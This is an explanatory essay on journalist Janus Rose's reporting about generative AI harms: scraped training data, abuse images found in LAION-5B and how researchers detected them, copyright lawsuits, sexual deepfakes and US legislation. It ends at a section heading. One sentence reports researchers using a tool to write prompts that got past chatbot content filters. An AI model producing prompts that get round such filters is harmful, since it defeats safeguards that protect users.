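# Janus Rose on the harms of generative AI: scraped data, deepfakes and safeguards

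## Janus Rose and her reporting on image generators

Janus Rose is a technology journalist and editor whose articles from 2023 to 2026 cover the harms of generative AI, programs that produce text, pictures, sound or video on request. She wrote the earlier articles for Motherboard, the technology section of Vice, and the later ones for the news site 404 Media. In many of them, she complains that companies build these programs on material taken from the internet without permission, that people use them to make sexual pictures of others without their consent, and that the companies do too little to prevent this. In a January 2024 Vice article about a bill before the US Congress, Rose treated fake nudes and fake celebrity advertisements as symptoms of a larger problem, which was that tech companies were building huge AI systems on data from the internet with "no robust mitigations against the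 harm they inevitably cause".

Vice lists Rose as a senior editor at Motherboard, a post she has since left. In her biography at Aftermath, a website about video games and their culture, she says she covers the effect of information technology on "resistance movements and marginalized communities", and she names The New Yorker, Dazed, The Intercept and the Village Voice among the outlets that have published her. Her stories fit that description. In the winter of 2023–24 she covered an archive of Palestinian websites from the 1990s and an artists' boycott over a Berlin rule on speech about Israel. For 404 Media she went to a New York party where trans people learned how to become harder to find online. In an essay for Aftermath she used the video game Final Fantasy VII to defend militant resistance.

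That background affects how she writes about image generators. She tends to start with the person in the picture or the person who made it, and covers the companies mainly through their press statements and court arguments.

### How an image generator learns

An image generator makes a picture from a written description, or prompt. Its developers collect an enormous number of captioned pictures, called a training dataset, and use them to tune a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. They never write rules for drawing a particular thing, such as a fox.

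Stable Diffusion, which the company Stability AI released in 2022, works by removing noise. During training, a program takes a picture from the dataset and mixes random speckle into it:

noisy picture = √a × original picture + √(1 − a) × noise

Here *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that the program picks afresh each time. With *a* close to 1 the picture hardly changes, and with *a* close to 0 hardly anything of it survives. The network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption, and from these it has to estimate the noise. The program then compares the estimate with the noise that it really added, takes the squared difference as the error, and shifts the network's values slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Then it moves on to another picture. (Stable Diffusion does this with a compressed version of each picture, to save computing power, but the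 principle is the same.)

The caption matters most when the noise is heavy. If an image is almost all speckle and its caption is "red fox in snow", a network that has already processed many pictures of foxes and snow can still make a decent estimate, because the image is probably orange in the middle and white around it. Over many rounds, the network learns to link words with shapes, colours, styles and faces. To produce a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and the user's prompt, removes a little of the noise that the network detects, and repeats this, typically dozens of times, until a picture remains.

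The method needs billions of pictures, each with a description, which is more than any company could commission. The web already had them, because people who post a picture online often describe it, either in a visible caption or in hidden text meant for blind readers and search engines. Developers therefore scraped websites, copying material automatically and in bulk, usually without asking the people who made it or who appear in it.

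An illustrator might post a watercolour on her website with the label "red fox in snow, watercolour". A crawler, a program that goes from one web page to the next, copies the code of her page. Another program searches that code for pictures with text attached and adds the watercolour's web address and label to a list. A third removes pairs whose words don't roughly fit the picture, but keeps hers because the label matches. A company that wants to train an image generator later obtains the list, downloads the watercolour and feeds it to the network with its label. Nobody has written to the illustrator. If she takes the painting down afterwards, the link stops working, but the company still has its copy.

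The list in this example resembles LAION-5B, the dataset behind Stable Diffusion. Jones (2023) reported in Fortune that LAION, a non-profit organisation, used web-crawling tools to build datasets of more than five billion image links. As Gizmodo explained, LAION-5B is a list of links with some information about each image, though people often speak of it as a collection of pictures. Anyone who trains a model on it has to download the pictures from the websites that host them. At least two parties therefore share responsibility for the copying, the one that compiled the links and the one that downloaded the files.

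Scraping also passes on the habits of the people who wrote the captions. *A Friendly Face* (2023), a study of stereotypes in the output of three image generators, found that all three produced more pictures of younger people, and that darker-skinned women were strikingly scarce. It suggests scraped captions as one possible cause. Some captions describe what is visible, while others interpret it or add information that the picture does not contain, and people tend to leave out whatever they take for granted. If one photographer writes "doctor" under a portrait of a man and another writes "female doctor" under a portrait of a woman, a network trained on both can learn to treat doctors as male by default, though neither photographer intended that. The study also notes that companies marketed Midjourney and Stable Diffusion as tools for making art, so ideas about what makes a picture beautiful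 may also have shaped the results.

### Deepfakes and likeness

A network can learn a face the same way it learns a fox. If thousands of photographs of a singer are captioned with her name, the name alone may be enough to produce her face. For someone with few pictures online, a user has to supply them, for instance by training the model a little further on a handful of photographs or by giving a single photograph to a tool that alters it.

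A deepfake is a realistic AI-made image, video or voice recording of a real person doing or saying something they never did or said. If a user asks an image generator for "a woman on a beach", it will normally produce somebody who does not exist. If the user asks for a named singer on a beach she has never visited, a convincing result is a deepfake. The program and the steps are the same in both cases. A viewer cannot always tell the two apart by looking, because the difference depends on whether the woman exists and what she has done.

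Definitions of "deepfake" vary. The Independent's *The deepfake Taylor Swift images prove sexual violence is still the weapon* uses a looser one, which covers any artificially generated image or video that depicts a person's likeness. In Vice in October 2023, Rose and her colleague Jordan Pearson gave as one example a sticker of Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, bent over naked, which a feature of Meta's Messenger app had generated. The sticker is a deepfake under the looser definition but not under the stricter one, because it is a crude cartoon that no one would take for a record of something that happened, though it may still be offensive to its subject.

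Likeness means a person's recognisable face, body or voice. Some laws let people control the use of theirs, separately from copyright. The photographer usually owns the copyright in a portrait, while the sitter has, at most, a claim over the use of her face. If a company scrapes the portrait, the photographer may object that it copied her work to train a model, and the sitter may object to what somebody later made the model produce. A licence from the photographer would resolve only the first objection. Rose's articles cover both kinds of objection, often side by side, so it helps to distinguish them when reading her.

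### The articles

Seven articles are the main source for her views on generative AI. Vice published the first four, and 404 Media the rest.

- **6 October 2023:** *Generative AI Is a Disaster, and Companies Don't Seem to Really Care*, with Jordan Pearson, on the weak safeguards of image tools from Microsoft and Meta.
- **20 December 2023:** *Child Sex Abuse Material Was Found In a Major AI Dataset*, on the discovery of abuse images in LAION-5B and the researchers whom it did not surprise.
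- **16 January 2024:** *Congress Is Trying to Stop AI Nudes and Deepfake Scams Because Celebrities Are Mad*, on the No AI FRAUD Act, a bill to give people rights over AI copies of their face and voice.
- **25 January 2024:** *Taylor Swift Is Living Every Woman's AI Porn Nightmare*, on fake nudes of the singer that were spreading on social media.
- **November 2025:** *'Slop Evader' Lets You Surf the Web Like It's 2022*, on the artist Tega Brain's tool for browsing the web as it was before ChatGPT.
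- **March 2026:** *This Web Tool Sabotages AI Chatbots By Making Them Really, Really Slow*, on Slow LLM, with which the artist Sam Lavigne wants to make people question their dependence on chatbots.
- **About June 2026:** *K-pop Fans Are Calling Out Creepy Deepfakes of Idols*, on fans who object when other fans make AI images and videos of Korean pop stars.

The last date is approximate. 404 Media published the K-pop article after her report on a party for Trans Day of Visibility (31 March) and before her piece on that year's "Summer of Ludd", a series of gatherings for people tired of technology.

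The two articles about artists' tools are not about image generators, but they show how her attention shifted. In 2023 and early 2024 she wrote mostly about what companies and lawmakers were failing to do. By 2025 she was writing more about what people do for themselves, such as filtering AI-made material out of their searches, slowing chatbots down, or going back to cassettes. *K-pop Fans Are Calling Out Creepy Deepfakes of Idols*, published in 404 Media, combines the two interests. In it, Rose wrote that without technical or legal safeguards, social shaming had become one of the few effective deterrents in the K-pop world.

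While at Vice, Rose also covered safeguards on text generators. On 3 January 2024 she reported on researchers who had used an open-source tool to write prompts that got past the content filters of ChatGPT, Bard and Bing Chat.

In these stories, Rose usually takes a development that others have reported and asks experts about it. One exception came in October 2023, when Motherboard tried Microsoft's image tool and published the results. For the article on Congress, she interviewed Carrie Goldberg, a lawyer who specialises in online harassment. For the one on LAION-5B, she spoke to Sasha Luccioni, an AI and data ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, and on K-pop she spoke to Sarah Keith, an Australian academic who studies its fans. The articles are therefore most useful for the arguments that she and her interviewees make, while the original research is a better source for the figures.

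### What is hers and what is not

Rose was one of several reporters on the same beat, and she did not break the LAION-5B story. The Stanford Internet Observatory discovered the child sexual abuse material in the dataset and reported it in *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. 404 Media then reported, in *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), that LAION had taken the dataset offline. Rose, still at Vice, credited both and added the researchers' reactions, as the full text at Donestech shows. The two newsrooms had close ties. Jason Koebler, one of the four founders of 404 Media, had been editor-in-chief of Vice's Motherboard for six years.

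Motherboard also covered the dispute between artists and image generators at length, though other reporters wrote much of that coverage. Under the heading "Midjourney", a popular rival to Stable Diffusion, Vice groups articles on the artists' lawsuit over Stable Diffusion, on art schools' responses to the new tools, and on Midjourney itself. The headings carry no bylines, so they give no basis for attributing any of these pieces to Rose. None of her dated Vice articles from October 2023 to February 2024 or her nine posts for 404 Media is devoted to Midjourney, but her Vice archive goes back further, so an earlier article may exist. Her LAION-5B piece is indirectly relevant to the company because the dataset was a source for both Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

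A Vice page under Janus Rose's name lists twelve articles without bylines, and only four of them appear among her dated articles. The other eight include one about the publisher of the card game Magic: The Gathering, which denied and then admitted using AI art, and one about the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Without bylines, these two articles are not evidence of her views on training data, because an editor's page may include work that she edited or commissioned.

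Robertson (2024) linked to her article on Congress in a Verge report on the DEFIANCE Act, a separate US bill on sexual deepfakes, and the business newsletter The Hustle quoted the same article. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, keeps a copy of her article *Child Sex Abuse Material Was Found In a Major AI Dataset* (2023) as one of eighteen reports on the LAION-5B case. These references show that people who follow the subject read her work, but not that she changed the course of a bill or a company's policy.

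## Training data taken without consent

In her December 2023 article on the abuse images in LAION-5B, available in full at the AI Incident Database, Rose relied on Abeba Birhane and Sasha Luccioni, who had expected something of the kind. The two researchers had co-written a paper about very large datasets.

Birhane, the paper's lead author, had already responded on Twitter. Her team had come across a lot of disturbing and illegal content in LAION's data that never made it into the paper, she wrote. She was sure that the private datasets of OpenAI, Meta and Google, which outside auditors rarely see, were "much worse than the open LAION dataset". Luccioni told Rose that the news was sad but unsurprising. Nobody wants to work on data "because it's not sexy", she said, and developers don't properly analyse these collections before they use them. Rose's argument, which leans heavily on both researchers,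 goes roughly like this:

1. Datasets this large are effectively impossible to filter or audit in full.
2. Companies eager to sell generative AI largely ignored the researchers who warned them about this, and built products on the datasets anyway.
3. Taking a picture off the list doesn't take it out of a model that has already learned from it, and adjusting the model afterwards leaves the cause alone.
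4. Developers therefore have to change how they collect data in the first place.

Rose also reported the researchers' view that the contamination was "the inevitable result of apathy". But if nobody can filter at this scale, as claimed, apathy can't explain the failure to filter. Both claims can be true only if people were careless earlier, when they chose to build and use a dataset too large to check.

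### How Stanford found the images

Most American institutions may not view child sexual abuse material (CSAM), even to verify it. Thiel, who worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, therefore had to find the images without looking at them. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) combined two kinds of fingerprint matching with a search for similar pictures and an automatic classifier.

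Thiel explained the procedure to Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. LAION had already scored every picture on how likely it was to be sexually explicit or otherwise unsuitable. Thiel's team took the entries with the highest scores and sent their web addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that reduces a picture to a fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. The team passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may lawfully view them and could remove false matches.

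The team then searched LAION-5B for the nearest neighbours of each confirmed image. Software can represent pictures as long strings of numbers, with similar strings for pictures with similar content. In one segment, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*, 27 matches led to 2,773 neighbours. Of these, 1,954 were still online, and PhotoDNA recognised 88 more abuse images. The team also used a classifier from the child safety group Thorn to look for images that nobody had catalogued. Finally, it compared LAION's records with a US database of exact fingerprints, which change completely if anyone alters the picture at all.

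The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reported that the team went through more than 32 million entries, about half a percent of the list. The team found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside experts confirmed 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023). Both of Rose's figures come from this result. In December she wrote "over 1,000", the confirmed count. In a January 2024 Vice article about a bill in Congress, she wrote that researchers had found "over 3,000 images", the suspected count, without saying they were suspected. The smaller figure is safer to quote, though even that includes some images more than once.

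Both figures are partial counts. About 30% of the links the team checked were already dead. If abuse images had disappeared at that rate, the 1,008 that survived would mean there were originally about 1,440 (1,008 ÷ 0.7). Thiel expected abuse images to disappear faster than other pictures, and his gut feeling was that the real number was two to five times what he had found.

The bigger problem with Rose's January sentence is its claim that the dataset had helped to train "almost every major AI system on the market". LAION-5B consists of captioned pictures, so she had grounds for a claim about image generators at most, and the evidence on those is mixed. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney both used it. Google told 404 Media that its generator Imagen never used it, and that only an unreleased research version had used an older, smaller LAION dataset. In Rose's own December article, Birhane had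 contrasted LAION's open data with the closed datasets of OpenAI, Meta and Google. Luccioni's claim that "pretty much all image generation models" had used some form of LAION's data is more defensible, but nobody outside the companies can check it.

### Whether the argument holds

Thiel told Hendrix that LAION could have removed every catalogued abuse image while building LAION-5B if it had consulted a child safety organisation. Known images can be recognised without anyone looking at them. Buschek and Thorp calculated in *Models All The Way Down* that viewing every picture in the dataset for one second each would take 781 years at eight hours a day, five days a week. LAION had relied on its own software and a set of keywords, including "underaged", a term that people who share such images are unlikely to use.

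LAION later showed that he was right. On 30 August 2024 it published Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of the list. LAION (2024) reported that it had compared the original with about 16 million fingerprints from two child protection organisations, and with others from Thiel. It said it had removed 2,236 links without opening any of them. It also removed about 65 million entries that had both a very high risk score and suspicious words in the caption.

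LAION called 2,236 an upper bound and said it refuted claims of many thousands of abuse images. That is too strong, because the figure covers only material that its partners had catalogued by July 2024. Exact fingerprints also miss resized or cropped copies. LAION itself concluded that current filters alone cannot guarantee protection at this scale. Rose's claim about filtering is therefore right only about images that nobody has reported yet.

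This strengthens her complaint about the people who built and used the dataset, since they skipped an available check. LAION's lead engineer wrote in a public chat in 2021 that there was "no guarantee" his team had caught all the illegal images. LAION advised on its website against using the data for finished commercial products, but Midjourney and Stable Diffusion used it anyway. Google's developers, by contrast, audited the older LAION dataset, found pornography and racist slurs in it, and did not release the first Imagen to the public. Stability AI said it had trained its models on a filtered subset, and that a different company, Runway, had released Stable Diffusion 1.5, the version Stanford examined. Stability AI would not tell The Register whether it had known about the abuse images.

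Luccioni's remark that "you can't remove stuff that's already been trained on it" has held up well. Taking LAION-5B offline did not change Stable Diffusion 1.5. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) noted that Runway removed that model from the hosting site Hugging Face in 2024, but by Thiel's estimate people had already built thousands of other models on it. A developer can train a new model on cleaner data, as Stability AI did for version 2.0, but many users who wanted explicit pictures stayed with 1.5.

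Thiel thought the abuse images probably influenced the model's output, but not necessarily by much, because a model can combine what it learns about sex from pornography with what it learns about children from ordinary photographs. Deleting all 3,226 suspected images would leave that ability intact. He suggested more drastic changes to such datasets, like leaving out either explicit material or pictures of children. This supports Luccioni's conclusion about collection better than the abuse images do.

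Collection has changed less than she wanted. LAION now urges other developers to obtain fingerprint lists before they build a dataset. That is an improvement, but the datasets keep growing. Buschek and Thorp describe CommonPool, which has 12.8 billion captioned pictures from the same web crawl as LAION-5B, and LAION has announced 13 million hours of video on its *News & releases* page. Commercial datasets are harder to judge. Stanford scanned only LAION's, as Jones pointed out, and Thiel said that newer versions of Stable Diffusion came with less information about their training. Birhane may be right that the closed datasets are worse, but she gave no evidence that others could check. LAION has had most of the scrutiny because it published its list.

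Even a perfect filter for illegal images would let through legal pictures that people object to because nobody asked permission to use them. These include an illustrator's watercolour and pictures from a 2013 operation, which one artist found in LAION-5B and had never agreed to share. Human Rights Watch sent LAION 399 links to other legal pictures that might reveal private information about children. LAION removed them as a precaution, although it could confirm the problem in only some of them.

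### Permission, credit, payment and work

Rose and Jordan Pearson took up that objection in their October 2023 article for Vice. They called the fear that AI tools ingest and regurgitate people's creative work "very real". They wrote that authors, musicians and visual artists opposed the tools because developers often trained them on scraped work without permission. AI had become a major sticking point in the strikes by Hollywood writers and actors, and some artists were suing after seeing the tools reproduce their work without compensation. Rose and Pearson also thought that internet trolls who generated offensive pictures of famous characters might force Disney into a confrontation with companies such as Microsoft and Meta. Disney and Universal later sued a different company, Midjourney.

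The passage mixes several grievances. In a lawsuit quoted by The Art Newspaper, a group of artists complain that companies used their images "without consent, credit or compensation", while the strikers also feared losing work. A remedy for one of these grievances may not address the others. A company could pay an illustrator a fee she never agreed to, or get her permission but leave her name off. Even if it did everything she asked, it could still use the model instead of hiring her.

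Copyright law deals best with permission, because it lets the owner of a work decide who may copy it unless an exception applies. Developers copy pictures to train on them. But the artist often isn't the owner, and an illustrator who has signed her rights over to a publisher can't refuse permission. Asking to be left out can also backfire. 404 Media reported that when a German stock photographer asked LAION to leave out his pictures, it billed him $979, saying his claim was unjustified.

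A copyright owner who can refuse permission can usually get paid too, by charging for use or suing for damages afterwards. Credit is harder to secure, partly because American copyright law gives most artists no general right to have their names attached to their work. Knowing Machines' *Andersen v. Stability AI* records that the artists' original complaint included claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts the removal of copyright information. But when a picture draws on patterns from billions of others, it is unclear whose name should go on it.

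Copyright does least for people who lose work to AI. A court can consider whether copying harms the market for the works copied, but nobody owns a style. An illustrator who loses commissions to a model trained entirely on licensed pictures has no copyright claim, and neither do the people whose jobs disappear when K-pop labels use AI to cut costs. Unions may be able to help them more. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America proposed that AI-generated text should not count as source material or replace a human writer. The digital rights group EFF explained that this might work because a studio that used an AI script would have no credited author and no copyright, which would give it a reason to pay a writer. The contract that ended the writers' strike in September 2023 included the rule on source material.

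### The defence of training

Rose reported in January 2024 that OpenAI had argued in a lawsuit that it shouldn't be punished for training on "illegal and copyrighted material", because building AI systems without it was "impossible". OpenAI used the word "impossible" in written evidence to a committee of Britain's House of Lords, where it was referring to copyrighted works, not illegal ones.

This defence is weak, since needing something does not entitle a company to take it for nothing. It also ignores the option of buying licences. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which speaks for rights holders, argues in a court brief that a robust market for training licences already exists. Getty Images, a picture library that sued Stability AI, signed a licensing deal with OpenAI in June 2026, but *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?* (Gould, 2026) describes it as an agreement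 to display pictures, so it is poor evidence of a market for training licences. OpenAI does have a point about scale, because nobody could negotiate with the owners of five billion web pictures one at a time.

A better defence is that a model like Stable Diffusion 1.5 is too small to be a compressed archive of everything it learned from. It fits into roughly four gigabytes, and the English part of LAION-5B alone lists 2.3 billion pictures. That leaves less than two bytes per picture, while a single uncompressed pixel normally takes three. In its reply to Disney and Universal, quoted in Graphic Policy's *Disney and Universal vs Midjourney takes its next steps as Midjourney responds* (2025), Midjourney compared training to the way people learn to draw, by "internalizing patterns and techniques through repeated exposure and practice". Getty had cited a distorted version of its watermark in a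 generated image as proof of copying. EFF replied that the model had merely learned that red-carpet photographs tend to have that watermark.

However, the average hides differences between pictures. One that occurs many times in a dataset leaves a stronger trace than one that occurs once, and Thiel warned that repetition could make a model produce lookalikes of real people. The comparison with a student also leaves out that the developer first downloaded a full copy of the picture. That copy needs a legal justification, whatever the finished model contains.

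In the United States the usual defense is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, how much the user took, and the effect on the original's market. AI companies say their purpose is new because they copy a picture to extract general patterns, not to display it. Opponents answer that the result competes with the people whose work went into it.

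EFF also makes a practical argument, which should worry artists most. If training required permission, publishers, studios and picture libraries could make the training rights to an artist's work a standard condition of hiring her. They would then own models that could replace her, while small developers and hobbyists could not afford to compete. EFF notes that game companies already make voice actors sign away these rights. Companies would then comply with a permission rule without giving most artists a real choice or more money.

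### The courts in late 2026

American courts have not settled the question, as Williams (2026) reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*. In June 2025, two federal judges in California sided with AI companies in cases about books. In the case against Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, Judge William Alsup held that training was fair use but that building a library of pirated books was not, according to Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025). Meta won the other case, but the judge said such copying would often be illegal. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that each ruling depended on the facts before the court.

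Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026, as Mills (2026) noted in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*. Anthropic paid because of how it had obtained the books, not because it had trained on them, so a company that bought or lawfully downloaded its copies would not face the same claim.

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit ruled against the AI company ROSS Intelligence in the first American appeal decision on AI training and fair use. ROSS had used summaries of legal points from Westlaw, a legal research service, to train a rival search tool. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case", in which a would-be direct competitor had used the material for a very similar purpose. She noted that ROSS's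 tool was not generative, since it only returned passages from existing court opinions. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, argues that the ruling should worry makers of chatbots and image generators. The argument is reasonable where a company sells generated pictures of the same kind as the photographs used to train its model, but the court did not decide such a case.

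The lawsuits to watch over image generators are the artists' case in California and Getty's in London. Both depend partly on whether a trained model contains the pictures it learned from. Sarah Andersen and two other artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art site DeviantArt in January 2023, and more artists later joined them. Judge William Orrick dismissed their publicity-rights and unfair-competition claims that autumn, as Crowell & Moring's *California Federal Court Trims Lawsuit Against Stability AI, Midjourney, and DeviantArt* (2023) reported. In August 2024 he let the main copyright claims proceed, including the theory that the model is itself an infringing copy. According to JIPEL, a law journal at New York University, he said that theory would depend on whether the model contains the artists' works in some form.

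A British judge has rejected a similar theory. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that Stability AI had trained Stable Diffusion in Britain (Tobitt, 2025). A company can apparently avoid a country's rules on copying by doing the copying elsewhere. Getty still claimed that the model was an "infringing copy" when it reached British users. Justice Joanna Smith dismissed that claim in November 2025 because, in her words, the model "does not store or reproduce any copyright works" (Engadget, *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case*). But she gave Getty permission to appeal, and the case was due before the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

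At Andersen's request, Orrick postponed a hearing in the California artists' case from November 2026 to 17 February 2027, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sarah Andersen's copyright lawsuit, the 1st filed v. AI companies* (2026). The hearing, on whether to decide the case without a trial, is now due more than four years after the case was filed.

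## Deepfakes and control over one's likeness

Rose's January 2024 article on Congress begins with fake TikTok advertisements, including one in which a robotic-sounding imitation of Taylor Swift promised viewers a free cookware set. Copyright doesn't cover a face or a voice, and Representatives María Elvira Salazar, a Republican, and Madeleine Dean, a Democrat, wanted to fill that gap with the No AI FRAUD Act.

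Vice reported that their bill would have given every individual "a property right in their own likeness and voice". A person could have sued over an AI imitation made without consent, and the right would have covered the dead as well as the living. The sponsors had musicians in mind and cited AI songs that mimicked Justin Bieber, Bad Bunny, Drake and The Weeknd, but the bill also covered sexual deepfakes.

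Rose wanted to know whether any of this would protect people who aren't famous. Carrie Goldberg, the harassment lawyer she interviewed, was doubtful. She said the drafters had written the bill "with an eye toward the property rights that celebrities and recording artists have", and that American law already treats the famous differently. As an example, she said a celebrity has some redress if a company uses a paparazzi photograph to make money, while an ordinary person can do little about someone who reproduces her picture for other reasons. Goldberg said people who misuse an ordinary woman's picture mostly want to embarrass or harass her, and they rarely have enough money to make a lawsuit worthwhile.

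### A singer and a pupil

Suppose a scammer clones a singer's voice and face to sell cookware, and a boy makes a fake nude of a girl in his class. Under the No AI FRAUD Act, their claims would have looked roughly like this:

| | Singer in a fake advertisement | Pupil in a fake nude |
|---|---|---|
| **What she must prove** | The clip imitates her, she didn't agree to it, and it harmed her, for example by costing her money | The picture shows her and she didn't agree to it; its sexual content counts as harm |
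| **Whom she can sue** | The scammer, and possibly the seller of the cloning tool | The classmate, and possibly the maker of the app |
| **What she can recover** | $5,000 per violation from the scammer, or her actual losses if they are greater, plus his profits | The same minimum from the classmate, but she has lost no fees and he has made no profit |

The pupil would have had less to prove than Rose suggested, and less than the singer. Rose wrote that people who aren't famous would depend heavily on proving harm, such as an injury or "severe emotional distress", but she also reported that the bill counted sexually explicit images as harm in themselves. Her worry applies better to fakes that humiliate without being sexual, such as a video that falsely shows a teacher shouting insults.

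Goldberg's point about money is stronger. The singer's endorsement has a market price, so her lawyers can calculate the fee she never received. The pupil might win $5,000 from a boy with no income and owe her lawyer more than that. Singers may also struggle to collect, since a cookware scammer may be anonymous or abroad, but they can afford to search for him.

Goldberg's objection leaves out one advantage of a property right. A US law known as Section 230 protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, but not from intellectual property claims. Salazar and Dean classed the new right as intellectual property, which could have let the pupil sue a platform that spread the picture, and a platform can pay damages that her classmate can't.

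But a lawsuit takes a long time, and a victim probably wants the picture gone right away. Sophie Maddocks, who studies image-based abuse at the University of Pennsylvania, said in Slate's *The Deepfake Porn Problem Is Bigger Than Taylor Swift* (2024) that removal is usually what victims need most. Goldberg also told Rose that websites should have to make removal simple, that search engines should stop directing people to apps that exist only to manipulate images of others, and that lawmakers should target those apps in the mainstream app stores.

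### Every woman's nightmare

Nine days after the article on Congress, Rose covered the fake nudes of Swift. Her headline called them "Every Woman's AI Porn Nightmare", and the line beneath it ended "We all saw this coming." According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 632*, the images came from a Telegram group and drew more than 45 million views on X before being removed.

404 Media's *The Taylor Swift Deepfakes Disaster Threatens to Change the Internet* begins the story six years earlier, with the first consumer deepfakes. Maddocks recalled that the actors and singers first targeted by deepfakes had warned that people would later use the technology against children and ordinary women. An independent researcher cited by Slate estimated that people made more than 143,000 deepfake porn videos in 2023, more than in all previous years combined.

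Any woman can be abused this way, but not every woman would get the response Swift did. X temporarily blocked searches for her name, the White House said it was "alarmed", Microsoft's chief executive appeared on NBC News, and her fans rushed to defend her. A 14-year-old whose classmates make a fake nude of her can't expect any of that. Maddocks said most victims go offline and don't talk about it, which is one reason nobody knows how many there are. She thought young women, Indigenous women and LGBTQ people were probably more at risk, as they are with other image-based abuse, but she had no figures for AI nudes.

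### Whether scraping is the cause

Rose's description of deepfakes as a symptom points to two separate causes, scraped data and missing safeguards. The evidence for them differs.

Scraping can't be the whole explanation for fake nudes, because they are much older than image generators. Maddocks cited research by the historian Jessica Lake on late 19th-century photographs in which someone had pasted the faces of high-society women onto nude bodies. In 2017, five years before Stable Diffusion, people began doing the same thing digitally with the bodies of adult film actors.

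Scraping made the fakes easier to produce and more convincing. Maddocks pointed to the millions of images of girls and women that developers took without consent for training data, and she said that the number of AI-generated nudes online rose tenfold within seven months of 2023. But a company could teach a model what bodies look like using licensed photographs and pornography. That model would be as dangerous to a schoolgirl who was never in the training data, because the abuser supplies her photographs himself.

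Rose's claim therefore applies better to a celebrity like Swift, whose face a model may already be able to generate, than to the ordinary women Rose was more worried about.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) provides the best figures on what abusers add to general models. It found almost 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes of particular people, 96% of which targeted women. Users had downloaded them about 15 million times, though this doesn't measure how many sexual images people made. For each model, someone chose a target and collected pictures of that person after a company had finished training the general model, so cleaning up LAION-5B afterwards would not have removed any of these deepfake models.

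These add-ons do need a general model that people can alter outside its maker's control. Rose's argument is stronger here, because a company decides what it releases and with which safeguards. Leaving explicit pictures out of the training data, as Thiel suggests, would also make sexual deepfakes harder to produce. But this would filter pictures by what they show, regardless of whether anyone agreed to their use.

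### What Congress has done since

The No AI FRAUD Act never came to a vote and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Its Senate companion, the NO FAKES Act, won unanimous approval from the Senate Judiciary Committee on 18 June 2026, according to McDermott's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026). It too would make voice and likeness intellectual property. Platforms would have to remove deepfakes that the person shown had not licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) put platforms' maximum liability at $750,000 per work. On 30 September, Senator Marsha Blackburn tried to pass the bill in the full Senate, but her fellow Republican Ted Cruz alone blocked it, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature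 bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

The DEFIANCE Act would do more for the pupil. Under the provisions listed in Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, the subject of a sexually explicit deepfake could sue anyone who knowingly made or shared it, or who requested and received it. She would have to show that the person knew she hadn't consented, or recklessly ignored whether she had. Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. She could use a pseudonym, and would have ten years to sue from her 18th birthday or the day she discovered the image, whichever came later.

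The bill meets part of Goldberg's objection. The pupil would not have to show that her likeness has commercial value, and she could sue without making her name public. But she still couldn't collect $150,000 from a classmate who doesn't have it. The bill also wouldn't help the singer in the cookware advertisement, because the advertisement isn't sexual.

The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act on 13 January 2026, but the House has not voted on it. CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) reports that Hilton, who says more than 100,000 explicit deepfakes of her exist online, went to the Capitol on 17 November to ask for a vote. One explanation for the delay is that Republican leaders don't want to give a victory to Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat who may run for president in 2028. Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026) relayed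 this from another outlet's unnamed sources, so the evidence for it is weak. If the House doesn't vote before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The Take It Down Act, a federal law that President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms must remove copies too, according to a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) notice that the Hays Post reprinted in September. Newsroom America reported on 20 May that the FTC, which enforces the removal rule, had sent warning letters to a dozen websites. In September the FTC published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) for people whose requests had gone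 unanswered.

Letters and a complaints page show that the agency is paying attention, but they don't measure how often platforms meet the deadline. The 48-hour deadline is also slow for a viral image. The Guardian reported that the fake nudes of Swift spread across X for almost a day, and one had 47 million views by the time X removed it. X could have done the same under the new law without breaking it. But 48 hours would be a big improvement for the pupil, whose picture may sit on a website for months.

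### Free speech

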